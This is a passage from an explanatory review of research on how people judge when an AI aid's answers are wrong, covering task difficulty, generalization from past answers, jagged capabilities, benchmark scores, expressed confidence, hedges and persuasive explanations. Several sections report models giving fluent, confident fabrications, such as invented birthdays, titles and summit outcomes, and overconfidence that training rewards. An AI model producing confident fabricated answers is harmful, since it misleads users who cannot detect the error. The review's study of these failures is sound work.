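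Every model was right less often as difficulty rose, and the correlation between difficulty and errors was strong everywhere except for the BLOOM models on addition. But the models were also unreliable on easy items, except for GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of even the easiest items right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

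Early models also often avoided questions, meaning they gave no usable answer, while GPT-4 almost always answered. Later models answered some of the previously avoided questions correctly but gave plausible wrong answers to many others. Much of the early avoidance was text that did not address the question, so later models had not simply become less cautious. Users still lost a cue, because a non-answer is easier to spot than a wrong answer. Avoidance also did not reliably increase with difficulty, so users could not assume that a model would decline questions it was likely to get wrong.

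In a second human study, participants read the models' outputs and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said that they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers on easy sums and on a wider range of scrambled words, which are simple to check. On the other tasks, they were prone to this error at almost every level of difficulty. The models' errors increased with difficulty but participants' rejections did not, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can recognize hard items but don't become suspicious enough of the answers. Participants relied too much on the models even though difficulty was a valid cue to error, and the fluency of the wrong answers may have contributed. Specialists might have done better.

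### Why the two studies disagree

The range of tasks probably explains part of the difference. Dreyfuss and Raux used school problems, while Zhou and colleagues used tasks ranging from three-letter words to graduate science and 100-digit sums. A relationship between difficulty and errors is easier to detect over a wider range, and ChatGPT's accuracy might well have dropped if Dreyfuss and Raux had included university math.

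Zhou and colleagues sorted the items into 30 groups by difficulty and correlated difficulty with each group's average result. Such a correlation can be very high even when difficulty is a poor guide to single answers. If a model's accuracy fell steadily from 90% in the easiest group to 60% in the hardest, the rank correlation between difficulty and accuracy would be perfect, but difficulty would explain only about 4% of the variation in whether individual answers were right. A user who distrusted the harder half of the items would distrust about 65% of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and about 45% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate).

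Grouping can't be the whole explanation, because Dreyfuss and Raux also compared ChatGPT's results across ten levels of difficulty and found no steady decline. The two studies show that whether an AI does worse on tasks people find harder depends on the model and the tasks, so a user can't assume that it will.

### Experts' ratings and newer models

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 405 questions came from papers published after March 2025, and the models had no web access, so they could not look up the results. The models were right 14–26% of the time, and scientists who answered questions in their own fields were right about 20% of the time.

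The scientists also rated each question from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for feasibility, meaning how possible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. They were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. Since they got 20% right overall, they can't have given the top rating to more than about a quarter of the questions.

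The models were also more accurate on questions that scientists had rated as easier or more feasible, although the 5% and 80% are the scientists' own scores and the models' scores may have been different. The models' own ratings were much less useful, because the models were right about 20% of the time whether or not they had rated a result as predictable.

One of the questions suggests why a scientist's rating might also apply to a model. The question was about a ratio that a particle-physics experiment had measured in collisions of gold nuclei. The scientist rated it easy and very feasible because an earlier run of the same experiment had found a value of about 0.4, and answered 0.4, which was within the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. A language model may have learned the earlier result from the same literature. If no earlier result or established theory points to the answer, both the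 scientist and the model have to guess.

The tested models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025. Human judgments of difficulty still predicted errors in these models, which are much newer than those Zhou and colleagues tested, at least when the judges were specialists who had worked through the questions themselves. Sehwag and colleagues did not test whether scientists would use their difficulty ratings to decide whether to believe a model's answer.

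### When difficulty is a usable guide

How hard people find a task best predicts whether an AI will fail at it when the same thing makes the task hard for both. A long sum has more steps in which either can slip, and an experiment without precedent leaves both short of information. The prediction is least reliable when people find a task easy because they have knowledge or perception that the AI lacks. For example, a pediatric radiologist easily recognizes a healthy infant's thymus, but a program developed for adults marked one as disease.

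Even when an aid makes more errors on tasks people find difficult, users may do worse by overriding it on those tasks, because their own accuracy falls too. Suppose that half the tasks are hard, that an aid is right on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and that a person is right on 95% and 40%. Always following the aid gives 75% accuracy. Overriding it on the hard tasks lowers this to 65%, while overriding it on the easy ones raises it to 77.5%. The person should take over on the tasks where they are more accurate than the aid, which in this example are the easy ones, even though the aid makes fewer errors on them.

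Difficulty is a better guide to which answers to check against an independent source, such as a reference book or a colleague. A nurse with time to look up only some of an aid's answers about drugs would usually do well to start with the harder questions, if she has found that the aid gets more of those wrong, but she can't assume the rest are correct. For the model whose accuracy fell steadily from 90% to 60%, checking only the harder half would miss about 35% of the errors.

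## Generalizing from a few observed successes and failures

Someone who has used an aid for a while can also judge it by how well it answered earlier questions. If a language model has answered five questions about French history correctly, its user may trust it with a sixth, and perhaps with one about Japanese history. Five right answers are weak evidence even about more questions of the same kind, because an aid that is wrong 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting five in a row right. An aid that is wrong 14% of the time has the same chance of getting 20 in a row right. The record is evidence about other kinds of question only if the user is right about which kinds the aid answers with similar accuracy.

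### Accuracy on a test and accuracy in use

Developers usually test a language model on a fixed set of questions. Its accuracy is the sum, over all questions x, of p(x) × t(x), where p(x) is x's share of the test and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. But users choose what to ask, so Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, replace p(x) with h(x|f), x's share of the questions people give model f. This share depends on what people believe the model can do, so a better model can be less accurate in use.

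In an example adapted from a research paper, a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic, so the user, who discovers this, gives it only the arithmetic questions. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The user sees it solve the hardest problems and trusts it with all three subjects.

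| | Model A, used for arithmetic | Model B, used for everything | Model B, used only where it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions given to the model | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Right answers from the model | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Total right out of 300 if the user answers the rest with 80% accuracy | 260 | 200 | 280 |

The user has assumed that what is harder for people is also harder for the model, since students learn single-variable calculus first. Whether this assumption does any harm depends on how well the user would do without model B, which still gives twice as many right answers as model A. If the user would get fewer than half of the remaining questions right alone, using B for everything would produce more right answers than using A for arithmetic and answering the rest alone.

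Vafa and colleagues prove that people can get worse results from the better of two models. This is possible whenever the better model is right everywhere the worse one is, and neither is always right or always wrong. It happens if a user asks the better model something it gets wrong and the worse model something it gets right. How often this happens in practice depends on how people generalize from the successes and failures they have seen.

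### How one answer changes belief about another

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that describes a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after the person has seen its answer to another. To measure it, they asked people online to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would get a question right. The participants then saw how the model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks and covered school and professional subjects as well as puzzles that language models find hard.

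In a pilot study with random pairs of questions, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. To find pairs that did, the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. The final dataset has 18,972 judgments, of which 492 are majority verdicts from at least eight people each. Because the pairs were selected this way, the dataset can't be used to estimate how often people generalize in everyday use.

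The study shows that people generalize in similar ways. On the 492 question pairs with majority verdicts, BERT predicted whether beliefs would change with an AUC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69. The wording of the questions therefore helps predict whether beliefs change, beyond what their subject predicts.

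Failures seem to change beliefs more often than successes do. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a change in belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high because BERT was trained on pairs selected for changing beliefs. However, the survey responses showed the same pattern. In one example, a correct answer to a basic color question was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to.

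Such inferences can go wrong even between questions that look almost the same. Meta's open model Llama-2 70B correctly identified a soccer player's position after a series of swaps, then failed on a nearly identical problem. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a sum wrong. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

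### Whether better models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models by how well people's beliefs matched their results. For each pair of questions the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers the second question correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score, so that 1 would mean complete confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one. Someone who gives wrong answers the weight α should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). If a mistake costs nine times as much as a right answer is worth, for example, this threshold is 90%.

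| Belief needed to use the model | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| At least 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| At least 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| At least 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, but the worst when wrong answers were penalized most heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

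The reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the answers a model gets wrong, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. These beliefs were also BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs of questions, not direct measurements. The score also doesn't simulate a person who stops using the model below the threshold. With an average belief of around 60%, a user who required 99% would rarely use either model. It is safer to conclude that people doubted GPT-4's wrong answers no more than Alpaca's, even though GPT-4 is much better, so users who rely on GPT-4 more often because it is usually right are no better protected when it is wrong.

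### Expecting an AI to be good at everything or at nothing

People might generalize better from several answers than from one. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either an AI or another person. Two thirds of the participants then saw both true scores. The researchers chose AI models about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so accurate estimates would be similar for both kinds of partner.

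Participants who never saw the scores expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Participants in a study by Kelly and colleagues expected an AI that was good or bad at one topic to be similarly good or bad at others. Their estimates of a partner's ability across topics were much more strongly correlated for AI partners than for human ones, even though the true correlations were similar. When a weak AI partner did worse than expected in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including math and video games, where they had already been underestimating it on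 average.

A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted participants' estimates better than one with a single ability, so participants did notice some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But even in the last round, their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average. By then they had seen its scores on 36 questions per topic, enough to estimate its accuracy with a standard error of about 8 percentage points if they remembered the scores and kept the topics separate.

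Someone with these expectations makes two errors. They distrust the aid in its strong topics after seeing it fail in a weak one, which raises the false-alarm rate. They also trust it too much in its weak topics after seeing it succeed in a strong one, which lowers the hit rate. The result fits the assumption, discussed under human projection, that whoever does a task has one level of ability.

This finding may be consistent with the pilot study, in which most pairs of questions left beliefs unchanged. One answer is weak evidence, so even a person who thinks all of an AI's abilities go together might not revise an estimate because of it, while a score out of 12 is harder to ignore. The participants judged trivia in January 2023, when few people had much experience with language models, and expectations may have changed since then.

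### Consultants and a task outside GPT-4's reach

Professionals can also follow an aid beyond its competence. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some instruction in writing prompts.

About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as thinking up a new shoe and planning its launch. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. The researchers gave the other half a single business case, which they had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. These consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete,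 but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

| Condition | Consultants who solved the business case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70% |
| GPT-4 and instruction in prompting | 60% |

Taken together, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the case right than those without it. Most of them could evidently have solved it alone, so the aid led some of them to errors they would otherwise have avoided. Instruction in using GPT-4 well did not help, but it was not designed to correct their beliefs about its limits.

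The experiment doesn't show why the consultants went along with GPT-4. Each consultant did only one part of the experiment, so they hadn't just seen GPT-4 succeed on the 18 other tasks. They may have generalized from earlier experience, found its answer persuasive or wanted to save effort. The researchers chose the case because it was hard for GPT-4, so the 19-point drop isn't an estimate of the average harm from using AI on work of this kind. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well solve the case.

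### Why the unreliable regions are hard to find

The word "jagged" has since become common for an AI that does well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes this unevenness mathematically. In his model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The aid knows the right answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side. The true answers wander randomly between those points. For a task at distance s from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

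s(X − s)/X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and rises to a maximum of X/4 in the middle. It averages X/6 over the whole gap. Long gaps are therefore unreliable, and the user can't see where they are.

Gans compares the line of tasks to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is 6.8 meters (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). When points are scattered randomly along the line, a task falls into a gap that is on average twice as long as the average gap. A test that sampled every gap equally often would make the aid look more reliable than users find it.

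This result depends on people's tasks being spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about popular subjects, which have plenty of training data, their tasks will cluster near the known points and they will meet fewer errors. Gans does not fit his theoretical model to data from real aids.

The model also shows how much a user could gain by knowing where the gaps are. Gans gives a perfect answer a value of 1 and not using the aid a value of 0. If an aid is just bad enough that using it on every task is worth nothing on average, then by his formula a user who could see the expected error on each task, and used the aid only where it helped, would gain about 0.34 per task. Improving the aid does not make the gaps easier to find. Doubling the number of supports under the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters and halves the average error, but 80% of the walk across is still on the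 longer spans.

The user has to learn where the aid is reliable by checking its answers. Each check also provides evidence about similar tasks, but how far the user generalizes depends on which tasks they consider similar. Gans shows that if the user always tests the aid where they are least certain, their greatest remaining uncertainty eventually falls at least as fast as γ/t, where t is the number of checks and γ is the most that t checks could reveal about the aid's reliability across all tasks.

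γ grows faster when tasks can differ in more ways. In one standard case, with reliability changing fairly smoothly between similar tasks (a smoothness parameter of 1.5), halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many checks if tasks differ in one respect. If they differ in ten respects, it takes about 20 times as many. A clerk who uses an aid to fill in one type of form can thus learn its limits much sooner than someone who asks it about everything. Gans calls this result a speed limit on learning, but strictly it is a guarantee of minimum progress for a user who tests systematically, and it doesn't rule out faster learning.

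Most users don't test an AI aid systematically, and cautious ones avoid the tasks on which they expect it to fail, so they won't notice if a later version gets better at those tasks. Gans assumes that new versions never get worse at anything. If that is false, experience with an old version can also lead users to trust the new one where they shouldn't. One remedy for both problems is to test the aid occasionally on both avoided and trusted tasks, using questions whose answers are already known.

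### When similar benchmark scores hide a difference

A user with little experience of an AI aid may start from published test scores instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, but a high rank on it does not guarantee usable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

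*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two companies' previous models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, led with an average of 65% each. The score is the share of the requirements for a human employee's work that the model's output met, so 65% is still a failed task. The round used only 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so a few results can move an average a long way.

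Nearly equal scores on the index can also hide differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 in math but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but found it bad at software engineering. Someone who chooses a model by its overall score could easily end up with the weaker one for their own work.

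Experience with a new model can mislead in the same way. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of such models is harder to describe now that it is no longer about simple errors. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. But when they asked the same model to design a graphic, with many examples of their house style, it crammed in too much information to be readable. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgment. Both of Epoch's tasks involved making charts, so how clearly a task is defined may tell a user more about whether the model will succeed than its subject does.

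## How fluency and expressed confidence affect error detection

A user can also look for signs of a problem in the answer itself. People who don't know something often hesitate, stay vague or contradict themselves, and listeners learn to notice this. An AI aid may give no such signs, because its output can look the same when a case is outside its competence.

### Why wrong answers look like right ones

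A typical classifier computes a score z for each class it knows and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The usual conversion, softmax, gives class i the probability

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gives a clear photo of a cat a score of 8 for "cat" and 6 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then 88%. A photo of an airplane might score −5 and −7, because it has few features of either animal. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so the user sees 88% for "cat" with both pictures.

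A language model generates its answer piece by piece, using probabilities learned from text. That text contains many sentences about birthdays, so the model can phrase one well, but a particular person's birthday may appear there once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, each in the requested format, but his birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots asked for the title of his dissertation each gave a different title, with a university and a year, and none of the titles or years was right.

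Errors can also have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. It processes text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than single letters, and a related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues also list unfamiliar questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, as a source of error. In all these cases, a wrong answer can be as short and definite as a right one.

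### The argument that training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, because both main stages of training lead to them. The first stage, pretraining, fits a model to a huge body of text. The researchers relate writing a valid statement to a simpler task, recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a higher probability than the statement would have if all possible errors were equally likely and nothing else were possible. The researchers prove that

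error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements it wrongly accepts or rejects. The ratio in brackets is tiny for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the training text contains statements the model would accept and how often its own output does. Pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fit the text better. A model that can't distinguish valid statements from errors at all misclassifies about half of the test statements, which puts its error rate near 100%.

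For facts that follow no pattern, the lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much was missing from the sample.

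A model could avoid all such errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would fit the training text badly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result, a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. Whether that makes hallucinations unavoidable depends on how one counts a refusal to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

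Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for doing so. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks scored answers this way. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

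"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. Similarly, a user who gives mistakes extra weight should follow an aid only when their belief that it is right exceeds a certain level. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses three points on average, so the model should decline. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties to discourage guessing.

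This arithmetic proves that guessing raises scores on most tests, but it doesn't show how much of models' guessing occurs because developers pursue those scores. Human raters may also contribute to the guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn a higher rating by inventing something plausible than by admitting ignorance. But training on ratings has also reduced how often models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

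Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran preregistered tests on commercially available models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, although models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates. A user who relied on the models' expressed confidence would therefore get too little warning on the tasks where errors were most common.

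### How people judge an explanation

Psychologists have long found that people treat tone, length and ease of reading as signs of expertise, especially when they are short of time. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a language model's answers from its explanations alone.

Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 multiple-choice questions at high-school to professional level, and gave GPT-4o short-answer trivia questions. For multiple choice, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its usual explanation, but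 not its confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers much better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78) than people's did (0.59 to 0.60). People also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50–63% right. It would not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

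In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths for 179 other people. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third kind of response gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People trusted long explanations most and answers without an explanation least. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. An explanation could reveal a mistake to someone who knows the subject, but most of these readers did not know it.

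The models also began each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their actual confidence. People gave higher estimates of the models' accuracy when the phrase expressed more confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the judgments in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. These estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and separated right from wrong answers better than those in the first experiment.

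This was a simulation, since nobody used an aid whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who used one might learn to rely on the wording even more. The better estimates also did not lead to better decisions. People who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help a person who has no better one, though it could prompt them to look the answer up, which this experiment did not allow for.

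Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write confident explanations even when their confidence in the answer is low. One is that the people whose ratings are used for training prefer detailed explanations. The other is that a model writes its explanation after the answer, so it produces text that fits that answer. The experiments don't directly support either reason.

### The effect of "I'm not sure"

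People notice explicit statements of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". They relied on it 68% of the time after the neutral phrase "I would answer it's", the same as after "I'm fairly sure it's". An answer without any expression of doubt can therefore be about as persuasive as a moderately confident one.

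In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether expressions of uncertainty help people catch errors. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, which participants could answer using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers from July 2023. Half the answers were wrong. For two groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…").

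| Group | Correct when the aid was right | Correct when the aid was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Aid without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Aid with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Aid with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly when the aid was wrong had rejected its advice. First-person hedges raised the hit rate (the share of the aid's wrong answers that people rejected) from 33% to 48%. They did not raise the false-alarm rate (the share of its correct answers that people rejected), which was around 10% in both groups. The overall gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. On questions the aid got wrong, people without it were still correct far more often, probably because they looked things up. About 93% of them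 reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedges.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right. In the impersonal group, people rejected 48.0% of wrong answers with a hedge and 32.8% of those without. But they also rejected 16.9% of right answers with a hedge, compared with 5.2% without. At these rates, hedging at random improves accuracy only if the aid is wrong on more than about 43% of questions. For an aid that is usually right, hedges help only if they appear mainly on its wrong answers.

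First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the aid overall. People who saw these hedges rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers that carried no hedge, compared with 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge. They also reported less desire to use the aid, so a company that wants people to keep using its product may have a reason to leave hedges out. The comparisons of right and wrong answers were exploratory, and the researchers used preset rules to exclude 38% of the responses they collected.

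### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can leave people worse off than no help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool one another. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation ChatGPT had written from those passages, or both. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

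| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT's single explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT's single explanations were right on 78% of the claims, so they raised people's overall accuracy from 59% to 74%. The Wikipedia passages were about as helpful (73%), but reading them took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, its explanation cut people's accuracy from 49% to 35%. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they apparently did not check the wrong ones more closely. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew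 nothing about the subject and had trusted ChatGPT.

Showing people arguments on both sides reduced overreliance, but they also rejected more correct conclusions. ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a false claim by inventing a detail. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT repeated this as fact in its supporting argument and correctly ranked him fifth in its opposing one, and some readers chose the wrong side. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

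Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, argue that fluent language, orderly structure and plausible references hide errors from readers, who rely on these features more as the task becomes denser. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots to 23 questions over three rounds. They tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant. In the last round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist. Gemini described the outcomes of an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels and cited credible sources about related subjects. When asked about changes in an invented UNESCO charter, it correctly said that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported this.

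The study's design only weakly supports its conclusion. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, although they did not know which chatbot had written which answer. The questions and the rating forms both changed between rounds, so either change, fatigue or practice could explain a change in the evaluators' behavior. Most importantly, no one compared fluent and awkward versions of the same answer, so the study can't show that fluency caused the evaluators to miss anything. It does give detailed examples of errors that researchers missed while looking for them.

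Si and colleagues did not vary fluency separately either. Their experiment shows that wrong explanations persuade people, but badly written ones might have persuaded them too. The evidence on length is stronger because Steyvers and colleagues varied it deliberately, although their longer explanations also contained more content.

### Contradictions, sources and strained arguments

People can sometimes recognize a wrong answer from the way it is explained. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation and rightly rejected it most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, ChatGPT said it was false that a man had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed both. Strained wording sometimes helped too. One reader who saw arguments for both sides rejected one because it seemed to be "trying too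 hard" to make the claim true.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people each answer eight yes-or-no questions with a fictional AI aid called Theta. They chose questions that most people get wrong without help. Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

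| What came with Theta's answer | Wrong answers people rejected (hit rate) | Right answers people rejected (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people reject fewer answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, but people still rejected wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones. This is partly because the questions were ones where people's own first guesses would usually have matched the AI's wrong answers.

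Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Although each contradiction was within a single short paragraph, people rejected only 30.3% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% of wrong answers with consistent ones. They rejected about 27% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of explaining. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often contradictions would lead people to reject right answers. Three questions are also too few to separate the effect of contradictions from other differences between the questions.

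Links to sources help mainly if people read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not use them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, whereas some in Oliveira and colleagues' study led to nonexistent pages or had nothing to do with the question. Several participants treated a lack of sources as a warning, but in this experiment it did not indicate an error, because the researchers had left out sources equally often for right and wrong answers.

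Asking a question again can reveal contradictions, as it did with the three birthdays. But in a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, then had them revisit the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking it why its answer might be wrong. Participants changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right, and became more confident in 19. Some said that getting the same answer several times had reassured them.

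These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. If newer models contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, readers will have fewer chances to catch errors this way.

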